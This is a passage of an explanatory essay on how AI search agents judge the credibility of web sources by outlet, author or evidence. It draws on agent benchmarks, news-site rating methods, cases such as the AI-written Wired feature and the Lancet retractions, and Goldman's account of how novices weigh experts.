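# Outlet, author or evidence: how AI search agents should judge the credibility of sources

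## How a search agent meets and chooses its sources

A search agent is a language model that searches the web, opens some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from what it reads. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek work this way when a question seems to need the web. "Deep research" products do the same for longer and produce a long report with citations. The agent can seldom test a claim itself, so it has to decide which pages to believe. Its readers mostly rely on that decision. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points out that users rarely check the cited pages themselves.

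A claim on a web page can be credible because of its venue, its author or its content. Venue credibility comes from the outlet that publishes the claim, such as a newspaper, a journal, a blog platform or a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review). Author credibility comes from the expertise and past accuracy of the person who makes the claim. Content credibility comes from the evidence and reasoning presented with it. A claim can have one kind of credibility and lack another. For example, a famous newspaper can print an unsupported remark, and a leading specialist can post a careful calculation on a personal website.

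Existing test sets separate venue, author and content credibility to different degrees. *AuthorityBench* (2026) has a model score a web domain from 0 to 9 for the "credibility, professionalism, official certification, or public recognition of the domain itself". One version of the prompt gives only the domain name, so it measures venue credibility fairly purely. Another adds the text of the page, which mixes venue with content. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each page eight scores. Two cover the venue (domain authority and transparent ownership), one covers the author's identity and credentials, and two come closest to content credibility (factual accuracy and neutrality). The other three are relevance, freshness and layout. The overall score averages all eight, so a well-known domain can make up for thin evidence.

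### One run, from question to citation

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). A fetch returns the text of one page. Before each action, the agent can see the user's question, everything the tools have returned so far and its own earlier actions. It continues until it chooses stop and writes the answer.

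The agent has to decide whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When a model answers from memory, it relies on its training data, and the reader has no URL, byline or references to inspect.

The agent then has to write a query. The same team studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The wording of a query probably already favours some venues. For example, "magnesium migraine randomized trial" should bring up more journals than "magnesium migraine relief". Agents also revise their queries using terms from earlier results, so a poor page in the first round can influence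 the next query even if the agent never cites it.

The search engine selects sources before the agent receives the ranked list. ChatGPT received about 14 addresses per query and 43 per prompt, while DeepSeek received about 5 and 14. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. Ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. Seo and colleagues compared ten models from five providers and found that the provider accounted for 96% of the variance in how well the type of source suited the question. They attribute this mainly to the search engines. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the search engine from that of other things a provider's models share, but it suggests that much of the selection happens before the model reads anything.

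The outlet matters most when an agent is choosing what to open, because the agent can see little else. The address identifies the outlet, the publisher writes the title to attract readers, and the snippet lacks context. The address may reveal the author's name if the page is on a personal website, and the snippet may include a sample size, but the agent can't rely on either. Testing how far the source label alone sways a model requires experiments that change the label and keep the text. Some systems give the model more information before it opens a page. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, used runs of Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Its search results include the page text, the publication time and an "authority level", so the model starts with someone else's judgment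 of the source.

Sometimes the agent relies on snippets and never opens the pages, which Yu and colleagues call "surface-level skimming". On 100 tasks from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, they counted it 20 times for GPT-5-mini and 17 times for MiroThinker-30B. Another model, GPT-5, assigned the error labels, and neither tested model is close to today's best, so the counts are better evidence that the failure exists than of how common it is now.

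An agent gets its first good chance to judge the author and the evidence when it opens the page, but the page often says little about either. Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, examined 615 pages that ChatGPT cited in answers to 100 health questions. Of these, 64.7% named no author, only 7.0% gave full author details, and 60.8% listed no references. Among pages from hospitals and other medical institutions, just 13.3% listed any references. The coding was largely automatic and probably missed some cases, since it found references on only 80% of journal pages, when nearly all would be expected to have them. Even so, an agent that opens a hospital's page on magnesium may well have only the hospital's name to judge it by.

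When pages disagree, the agent has to compare sources, and agents have a poor record of doing so. Yu and colleagues found that 10 in 100 reports from one research framework, and 23 in 100 from another, ignored a contradiction or relied on whichever source came up early or prominently. Zhao and colleagues audited 256 real Yuanbao runs, all with final answers that the service's own checker had accepted. Among the runs that reached the test for conflict, 32 failed to mention a disagreement, while about 20 acknowledged one.

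A more common fault in the same audit was citing several web addresses that led back to a single origin, which happened in 85 of the 256 runs (33.2%). Corroboration means support from a second source that did not get the claim from the first. If three health sites repeat one press release about magnesium, the agent has only one source for the claim.

An agent also judges credibility when it stops searching, because it is treating the evidence it has found as good enough. Models differ widely in how often they stop too early. On 100 tasks from XBench-DS, a test of multi-step web searching, Yu and colleagues judged that GPT-5-mini stopped too early 75 times and MiroThinker-30B once.

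The agent's last step is to cite sources. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the URLs it had received, DeepSeek 34.1% and Grok 1.8%. The cited pages tended to come from domains with a better Tranco rank, a measure of a website's popularity, than the results as a whole. Amani and colleagues interpret this partly as a preference for authority, which seems generous because many popular sites publish whatever their users post. They also found that between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the product and the setting, matched a page that the agent had retrieved but not cited. A match doesn't prove that the model took the claim from that page, but it does mean that the citations may be an incomplete record of the sources the agent used.

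### Support is one question, reliability another

A checker can test whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it, but that doesn't establish whether the page is credible. If a supplement shop writes that magnesium stops all migraines, and an agent repeats this with a link to the shop, the citation is accurate but the reader still has no good reason to believe the claim. The reverse also happens when an agent cites an excellent trial for a number that appears nowhere in it.

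Most citation scores measure only whether a page supports the statement that cites it. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), on a system for writing research reports, warns that FACT, one such score that it uses, does not by itself establish the source's authority or the truth of every claim. Checking only that links work and lead to relevant pages reveals even less. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a test of 14 models, the links generally passed both checks, yet factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider.

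Seo and colleagues checked 761,495 citations for both support and source type. They used a language model to compare each citing sentence with the cited page and found that 30.6% of citations distorted their source. They also found that 27.1% came from a type of source that their scoring table rated as unsuitable for the subject. Most citations with one fault did not have the other, as 22.2% of all citations failed only on support and 19.8% only on source type. A good score on one check is therefore poor evidence about the other. GPT-5 rarely cited an unsuitable type of source (8.0%) but often distorted what it cited (42.3%), while Claude Haiku distorted its sources much less often (12.3%) but cited unsuitable types much more often (30.1%).

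In their August 2026 survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues wrote that no current benchmark audits the whole chain of claim, citation, source passage and source reliability. They added that for deep-research agents the signal exists only in fragments.

That was slightly too strong when they wrote it, because Seo and colleagues had already combined a check for support with a judgement of the source in May. But they judge the source using a table of ten subject areas and six types of publication, without considering the evidence on the page. SourceBench does assess the page, but its only inputs are the user's query and the cited addresses, so it cannot test whether the page supports the agent's sentence. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) rate the type of each source cited in answers about the news and flag state-controlled media. Separately,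 they check the answer's claims against outside evidence. Neither step tests whether a given source supports the claim next to it.

The nearest thing to the full chain is the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues released in October 2026. Its judge works through six layers and stops at the first failure:

1. A central claim cites a real and relevant page.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages have independent origins.
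4. The answer has not missed a conflict among the sources.
5. The answer describes the agreement without overstating it, or attributes the disagreement to the right sources.
6. If there was a disagreement, the answer settles it by weighing authority, date and internal consistency.

In the last layer, authority counts only when sources conflict, so an answer that rests on two independent but unreliable websites can get the top label if they agree and nothing else in the results contradicts them. The team states that the score measures how well the retrieved evidence supports an answer, and that factual correctness needs a separate check.

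*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that compares research reports from nine systems on 40 tasks, with criteria for both the quality of sources and the support they give. Its judge can open the cited pages and search further, but does so only for claims that could affect the verdict on a report. The survey's statement therefore still holds if read strictly, because none of these benchmarks checks, for every cited claim, whether the source's evidence justifies believing it. They do come closer to this than "fragments" suggests.

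### When venue and evidence disagree

The magnesium question can show why the missing link matters. The table gives four invented pages that might turn up in the same search.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong venue** | A medical journal publishes a trial with its protocol, the number of attacks in each group and the full data file. | A large hospital's website states that magnesium "is known to help" and names no study. |
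| **Weak venue** | A neurologist's personal blog reworks the trial's data file, finds that the authors counted some patients twice and posts the calculation. | An unsigned page on a supplement shop's website states that customers report relief. |

An agent that judges sources only by venue and one that judges them only by evidence would agree about the journal and the shop but disagree about the hospital and the blog.

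An agent can easily misjudge the hospital page. The address looks good in the results list, the agent can quote the page faithfully, and it would very likely accept the page if it used a table of source types. None of these steps requires the agent to look for a study. The statement may be true, and the hospital may have good evidence that it didn't list, in which case trusting the venue works, but the agent can't tell from the page.

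The agent's likely mistake with the blog is never opening it. The scheme that Seo and colleagues use treats a personal blog as an unsuitable source for a medical question, whatever it contains. As a rule of thumb, that may be right more often than it is wrong. But when it is wrong, checking the answer's citations won't reveal the error, because the check covers only pages that the agent cited. In this example, the error also makes the agent more likely to misjudge the journal article, which looks sound until someone reads the correction.

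Even after opening the blog, the agent would have to find the data file, repeat the calculation and check that the neurologist hasn't made a mistake too. Reading the outlet's name off an address takes almost no work by comparison. ChatGPT's users saw an average of some 43 addresses per prompt, and an agent can't do such detailed checks for every page.

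## Judging by the outlet

An agent that has only a web address can guess how credible a source is from the outlet's type or from what other people have found out about it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting sources, uses two terms for this from earlier research on human readers. Presumed credibility is based on general assumptions, such as that a newspaper is more reliable than a social media account. Reputed credibility is based on third-party reports. An outlet rating expresses reputed credibility as a number, which is only as reliable as the method used to produce it.

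### How rating bodies score an outlet

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists rate news sites. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, analysts mark each site pass or fail on nine criteria. Each pass earns points, which add up to a score out of 100.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
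| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

The score mostly describes an outlet's habits. A site that fails only the first criterion would get 78 points, which is "Generally Credible" (75 to 99). Failing the first criterion is a listed reason for failing the second, so 60 may be a more realistic maximum, but that is still "Credible with Exceptions". Such a site would probably also lose points for its headlines or corrections, so it may rarely score this high. A site can also pass the first criterion despite publishing some false articles, if they are minor or it corrects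 the major ones quickly.

NewsGuard does not score platforms, which it defines as sites that mainly carry users' own posts with little vetting. If the neurologist who corrected the magnesium trial posted the calculation on a blogging platform, an agent that looked up the address would find a description of the platform but nothing about the neurologist.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) is a website that rates outlets for political bias and factual reliability. Its *Methodology*, updated in August 2026, bases the rating for factual reporting on four weighted parts: failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). Each part is marked from 0 to 10, where 0 is best. In the site's example, marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 give a weighted average of 5.45, which is rated "Mixed". Reviewers must read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and may read much more.

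MBFC bases its fact-check mark on the number of uncorrected failed fact checks over five years, without adjusting for how much the outlet publishes. Ten failures earn the worst mark whether the outlet ran 500 articles or 500,000. An obscure site may have a clean record because no fact-checker ever looked at it. MBFC's reviewers partly make up for this by adding cases of misinformation that they document themselves.

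MBFC then calculates a ten-point credibility score, with up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of bias, up to 2 for web traffic and 1 for being at least ten years old. A small, new outlet with a strong political slant and "Very High" factual reporting would score 4 + 1 = 5, which is "Medium Credibility". A large, old outlet with a mild slant and "Mixed" factual reporting would score 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, which is "High Credibility". The *Bangkok Post*, one of MBFC's own examples, has "Mixed" factual reporting and would have scored 6 without a one-point deduction for limited press freedom in its country. An agent judging how often an outlet is right should therefore use the factual rating and ignore the combined score.

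Rating bodies cover only part of the web. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports covering more than 35,000 sources, and Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 9,850 live ones. Wikipedia's editors also keep lists of sources for their own use. Most personal sites, small organisations and specialist blogs are on none of these.

### Ratings from readers and from language models

Ordinary readers can supply ratings more cheaply than experts. In 2019 the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two surveys, each of about 1,000 Americans, who rated their trust in 60 news sites, including mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites and sites that published false stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* reports that in one survey, on a scale from 1 to 5, Democrats gave mainstream outlets an average of 2.9 and Republicans gave them 2.3. Both groups gave hyperpartisan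 sites 1.8, while Democrats gave false-news sites 1.9 and Republicans gave them 1.7. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

Much of this success seems to come from familiarity. People distrust sites they haven't heard of, and the crowd did much worse when the researchers left out raters who didn't know a site. Rand's explanation in MIT News is that people who know fake news outlets mostly like them. The test shows that readers can tell famous newspapers from unknown hoax sites. But it had no category for good but obscure sites, so it gives little evidence of how readers would treat an unknown specialist.

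Crowds also struggle to tell which established outlets are trustworthy. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-expert annotators marked about 95% of mainstream news media as trustworthy. The paper calls this an overestimate and suggests that the outlets' popularity caused it.

A language model can rate an outlet from memory. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave nine models only the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or return −1 for any site they didn't recognize. All nine rated Reuters above 0.9. Their ratings were much less certain for unpopular sites, and only 3,077 sites got a rating from every model. The paper's 2025 revision covers models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, which are well behind today's.

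Within each family of models, the larger ones refused more often and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. An agent that made this mistake in a search about Lyme disease would judge a medical page by an animal-rights group's reputation. A refusal is more useful because the agent then knows to look for something other than the outlet's name.

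An outlet's rating can also be built from its articles. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets and hid the outlets' names. A language model compared each article with evidence from a Google search and classed it as factual, mixed or misleading. A simple classifier then predicted the outlet's factual rating from the totals. Recent articles counted for more. Each article's weight was 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of years between it and the outlet's newest article, so an article two years older than the newest had a third of its weight.

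The weighting raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, which suggests that old articles can mislead a rater about what an outlet is like now. The method also works for new outlets with no reputation yet. But "accuracy" here means a match with MBFC's rating, so the experiment didn't test whether MBFC was right. Rating one outlet also takes dozens of article checks, and an agent with a single claim to verify might do better to put that effort into checking the claim.

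### How far the raters agree

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and MBFC. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The team then estimated the missing ratings statistically and calculated the single score that best captured what the sets had in common. This score accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings, and the team published it for 11,520 sites. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback has since taken a similar approach in its *Consensus Credibility Scores*, which cover 24,000 domains.

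The raters do agree, but the sites in the comparison range from Reuters to Natural News, and those two are easy to rank. Raters can still score the same outlet very differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, MBFC gave Common Dreams 0.75, while a group of professional fact-checkers gave it 0.03. NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92, and the fact-checkers gave it 0.58.

Cut-offs don't carry over between sets either. A cut-off of 0.60, which NewsGuard's guidelines used, would fail 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the two groups chose different sites. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so every site missing from it got the top score of 1 in the comparison, including whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers rated 0.

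Raters can agree with each other and still be inaccurate, because they may rely on the same fact checks, reward the same professional habits or share the same political assumptions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the sets of ratings removes biases peculiar to one set but not biases common to all of them. A direct test, which Lin and colleagues did not run, would check a random sample of claims from each outlet and compare the share that proved accurate with the outlet's rating.

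In Yang and Menczer's study, the language models' ratings of outlets had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings, which came from Lin and colleagues' combined list. The models clearly share something that the experts don't, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. Yang and Menczer also found a liberal bias in all nine models. So if an agent asks a second model to confirm its opinion of an outlet, the second opinion adds less information than it appears to.

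Even so, the experts' ratings aren't the standard of truth. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models that read images respond to news brands, uses MBFC as its benchmark but treats a match with it "as evidence of alignment with one professional standard". Every score in this field that takes an outlet rating as the right answer should be read with the same caution.

### What an average hides

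Even a rating that gave the exact share of an outlet's articles that are accurate could be badly wrong about the page an agent is reading. Suppose a business magazine publishes 900 articles by its staff and 100 by outside contributors, whose work the editors barely check. The staff articles are accurate 97% of the time, and the contributors' articles 60% of the time.

| | Articles | Accurate | Inaccurate |
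|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 900 | 873 | 27 |
| Contributors | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Whole magazine | 1,000 | 933 | 67 |

An agent that applies the magazine's 93.3% average to a contributor's article expects a 6.7% chance of error, when the real figure is 40%, about six times as high. Applying the average to staff articles slightly underrates them. The contributors write a tenth of the articles but produce 40 of the 67 bad ones. Lin and colleagues note that using their own ratings assumes that everything on a site is of equal quality, which is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case". Media Bias/Fact Check likewise asks researchers to keep to the "intended source-level scope" of its data.

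The agent can correct for this if it can see who wrote the page. Many sites mark contributed, sponsored or opinion pieces in the byline or URL, and for those pages 60% is a much better starting point than 93.3%. But the correction only works if someone has measured the contributors separately, which the rating bodies described above don't do.

Search makes this problem worse, and an agent can't tell that from the byline. When an agent searches for a surprising claim, the search engine returns pages that make that claim, so the articles it sees from the magazine aren't a random sample. False articles are probably more likely than true ones to make surprising claims, since an accurate reporter can write only what is true.

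Suppose that 2% of the magazine's accurate articles and 20% of its inaccurate ones contain a claim surprising enough to match such queries. About 19 accurate articles and 13 inaccurate ones would then match, so only 58% of the pages the agent is likely to meet this way would be accurate, although the magazine's average is still 93.3%. For staff articles alone, the figure would fall from 97% to about 76%. The 2% and 20% are made up, and the effect would vanish if true and false articles were equally surprising. But an agent that uses a newspaper's general reputation to support the newspaper's most startling claim is relying on the rating where it is least likely to hold.

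### Weak claims in respected outlets

In May 2025 *Wired* published a feature about couples who marry in online spaces such as the game Minecraft. The byline was Margaux Blanchard, a name that also appeared in *Business Insider*. Both publications later withdrew the articles over concerns that they were AI-generated fiction, as Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication *Press Gazette* (*Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*). TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles* reports that at least six publications had run articles under the name. *Business Insider* went on to delete at least 34 articles under 13 other bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*.

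*Wired*'s normal editing didn't catch the story. *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025) quotes the magazine's own account, in which the writer took edits promptly and pleasantly and raised suspicion only when she couldn't supply the details needed for payment. Two AI-detection tools then rated the text as likely human-written. *Wired* also admitted that the piece had not had a proper fact-check (Tobitt, *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*).

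An outlet's reputation rests on checks like that one, and a reader can't see when the outlet has skipped them. For about two weeks, the story was on *Wired*'s website, in the same design as the magazine's best reporting. Searching for the people quoted in the story would have been more useful than looking up the magazine, because *Press Gazette* found that they didn't match any real people.

The *Chicago Tribune*'s most widely viewed vaccine story of early 2021 contained no fabrication. Its headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating why. But the headline encouraged readers to conclude that the vaccine had killed the doctor, and an unexplained death is very weak evidence for that.

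In a 2024 *Science* paper, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure how much stories of this kind mattered. CIDRAP's report *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes the method. The team asked thousands of people how the headlines of 130 vaccine stories affected their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The team used both sets of answers to predict the effect of each of 13,206 vaccine-related links that circulated on Facebook between January and March 2021, then multiplied each effect by the link's number of views.

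Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. The *Tribune* story alone reached more than 50 million people. Flagged links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, compared with 2.28 points for unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine, a 46-fold difference. These estimates extrapolate from survey answers about headlines to some 233 million users, so the exact ratio deserves less weight than the gap in views. They also cover only intentions, since the team did not count actual vaccinations.

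Filtering out low-credibility outlets would have done little here, because only 5.1% of the views went to links from such domains, according to MIT Sloan (2024). The *Tribune*'s score of 0.92 was reasonable, since the newspaper reported the facts correctly. The damage came from what readers inferred, which the score doesn't cover. An agent asked whether COVID vaccines kill healthy people could quote the story word for word, cite a highly rated newspaper and still mislead its user.

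### Medical journals and journal rank

Medical journals check papers much more thoroughly than magazines check freelance features, yet some of the best known have published claims that proved false. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that raised a possible link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. The paper described 12 children and had no comparison group, and the researchers wrote that they had not proved an association. The journal retracted it in 2010, after an inquiry by Britain's medical regulator. Readers needed that inquiry to learn of the misconduct, but anyone who read the paper in 1998 could see that 12 selected cases were very weak evidence of a link.

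In 2020, two papers based on data from the company Surgisphere appeared to have strong evidence. One, in *The Lancet*, covered some 96,000 COVID patients in 671 hospitals and linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The other, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, studied heart disease and blood-pressure drugs. Outside researchers noticed oddities in the data, including more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded at the time. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors the full data, and both journals retracted the papers on the same day in June, less than two weeks after the *Lancet* paper appeared. Both the venue and the visible evidence would have misled a careful agent. The problems emerged when researchers compared the data with outside figures and auditors then asked for the full data.

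People remember failures in *The Lancet* and forget those in minor journals, so famous scandals can't show whether leading journals are less reliable than others. *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018), by the neurobiologist Björn Brembs, reviews studies that compared journals' rank, usually based on how often their papers are cited, with measures of sound method. In crystallography, models of molecules in top journals had more flaws than those elsewhere. In psychology and neuroscience, papers in higher-ranked journals had no better statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect that exists). Brembs concludes that reliability does not rise with a journal's rank and may fall in several fields.

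Later work supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Michael Dougherty and Zachary Horne, 2022) used three large collections of behavioural and brain research to examine errors in reported statistics, the strength of the evidence and whether results replicated. A journal's impact factor, its average number of citations per recent paper, predicted these only weakly and inconsistently, and sometimes in the wrong direction. These results are good reason not to treat publication in a top journal as a guarantee of quality, but they aren't enough to justify treating it as a warning sign.

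In *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2020), Ludo Waltman and Vincent Traag answered the broader objection that judging a paper by its journal's average is a statistical error. They showed that the average can be a better guide to a paper's value than the paper's own citation count, if the journal's papers are of similar value and citation counts are a noisy measure of it. Their argument concerns citations and doesn't rebut Brembs's evidence about methods, but the same reasoning applies to an agent that can't follow a paper's statistics. The agent's own verdict may be so unreliable that the journal's average is the safer guide.

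Brembs's evidence also covers a narrower range of outlets than an agent encounters. He compared scientific journals with one another, so the finding that the most prestigious are no more reliable than the middling ones doesn't apply to a comparison between a journal and a supplement shop.

AI has also made it harder for venues to filter papers, because it has made papers easier to write. In October 2026 the preprint server arXiv announced in a notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that it would accept at most two papers a month from each submitter. According to the notice, monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv calls the cap a stopgap, and it doesn't change the fact that moderators never vouched for the results of the papers they let through. An agent can infer from a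 paper's presence on arXiv that it passed a light screening, but moderators have less time for each paper as submissions grow.

### What outlet ratings are good for

The best argument for outlet ratings is that they are quick and easy to use. One lookup covers every page on a site, takes a fraction of a second and requires no understanding of the subject. The agent can also look up a rating before it reads anything, which can help it decide which pages to check carefully.

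An outlet's rating is also hard to fake with a single article. Anyone with a language model can give a false article a confident tone, a list of references and an invented expert, which might impress an agent that judges only the text. Making the article appear to come from an outlet like Reuters is far harder. The forger has to get it past an editor, as happened with the Blanchard articles, or build an imitation of a known news site, which an agent can expose by checking the exact address. Unlike a throwaway site, an established outlet also has a reputation to lose, which gives it a reason to correct mistakes.

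These advantages are greatest for the lowest-rated outlets. Readers of both parties and professional fact-checkers agree about hoax sites, and an agent with 40 results and time to read five loses little by putting those sites last. A high rating is less conclusive, particularly for a contributor's article, a startling claim or a conclusion that the article never states. Even a low rating can be wrong for a particular page, since poor sites often reprint reports from the Associated Press and other good sources. The agent can then look for the original report and cite that instead.

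## Judging by the author

NewsGuard doesn't rate platforms, so an agent that finds a report on Substack or a preprint on arXiv has to judge it by the author or the evidence. An author's name helps most if the agent can find out how often that person has been right.

### What an author's record can contain

An author's record is easiest to judge on forecasts, because everyone eventually sees what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so anyone with a higher score would have done better by answering 50% every time. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus publish scores, but few people who write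 web pages have made forecasts that anyone could score.

If other teams have repeated a scientist's experiments and got the same results, that is strong evidence of sound work, but nobody repeats most studies. Retractions are easier to find, because an agent can search the Retraction Watch database by author. Finding none may only mean that nobody has checked the scientist's papers for errors. An agent that simply counts retractions would also penalize scientists for withdrawing papers after finding their own mistakes, which is to their credit. Newspapers usually attach corrections to articles and don't list them by reporter, so an agent would have to check a reporter's articles one by one.

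Credentials and conflicts of interest take less effort to check. Universities list their staff, medical boards list licensed doctors, and journals print authors' declared interests. A US government database, Open Payments, shows what drug companies paid individual doctors. But credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. A licence would confirm that the blogger who corrected the magnesium trial is a neurologist, but it wouldn't show how many of the blogger's earlier corrections held up. The agent also needs a name to make these checks, and most of the health pages that Jacques and colleagues examined didn't give one.

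### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably decide between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence, each with a weakness.

| Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The novice can't check the technical premises |
| Agreement from other experts | They may all be repeating one person |
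| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | The appraisers may share the same mistakes |
| Interests and biases | Both experts may have them, and a bias that a whole field shares is hard to see |
| Past track record | The novice can seldom find it |

A novice who can't follow a debate between two experts can still notice when one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. The first probably knows more. Goldman warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without the knowledge. His warning matters more now that anyone can have a language model write a fluent reply to every objection.

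Goldman used probabilities to show when agreement adds support. Let H be the claim, X the fact that one expert believes it, and Y the fact that a second expert does too. The strength of their joint testimony is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the testimony is if H is true than if H is false:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = (P(X | H) / P(X | not H)) × (P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H))

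Suppose the first expert would endorse the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, which gives a ratio of 4. If the second expert repeats the first one's opinion 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the second expert's factor is 1 and the total stays at 4. Adding a hundred more experts like that wouldn't change the total. But if the second expert checks the work, and would agree 80% of the time with a true claim and only 40% with a false one, the factor is 2 and the total rises to 8. The second expert therefore adds support if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, even if they aren't fully independent.

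On authors' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove distortion, because companies may simply pay for studies of drugs they expect to do well. But a favourable conclusion from a company-sponsored analysis still gives an agent little information, since 95% of those in the study reached no unfavourable conclusion.

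Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can count an expert's correct answers even if they can't judge them at first, because many answers become easy to check later. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Similarly, a driver who understands nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Once a novice has verified a few experts this way, the people those experts trained or vouch for become more credible too.

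Goldman conceded that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research the witnesses, but a search agent can research an author if the records are public. The agent may also understand some of the arguments. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between assessing the issue and assessing the people who testify about it, and finds assessing the issue extremely unpromising for novices because experts' training gives them such an edge. That is much less true of a strong language model, which is not a novice in many fields.

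### Credible people in fringe venues

In November 2002 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a preprint on arXiv, and he posted two more in 2003. Together the three preprints proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes that had been open since 1904. Perelman never submitted them to a journal. Several teams spent about three years working through the argument and filling in details, and they confirmed the proof. In 2010 the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him a million-dollar prize, which he refused.

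Many people had posted or published false proofs of the conjecture before, so the venue gave readers no reason for confidence. But Perelman's record did, because he had solved another well-known problem in geometry in 1994. His record was a good reason for specialists to read the preprints, but not a good enough reason to accept the proof, which is why the checking took years.

The chemist Linus Pauling had an even more impressive record, with Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, when he began to argue that very large doses of vitamin C could prevent colds and treat cancer. He made the claim about colds in a popular book in 1970. He published the claim about cancer in 1976 in a far better venue, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which let academy members like him contribute their own papers. He and a co-author compared 100 patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 earlier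 patients who hadn't, so other differences between the groups could have produced the result. Two randomized trials at the Mayo Clinic then found no benefit against cancer. Taking vitamin C regularly may shorten colds slightly, but it doesn't prevent them in most people.

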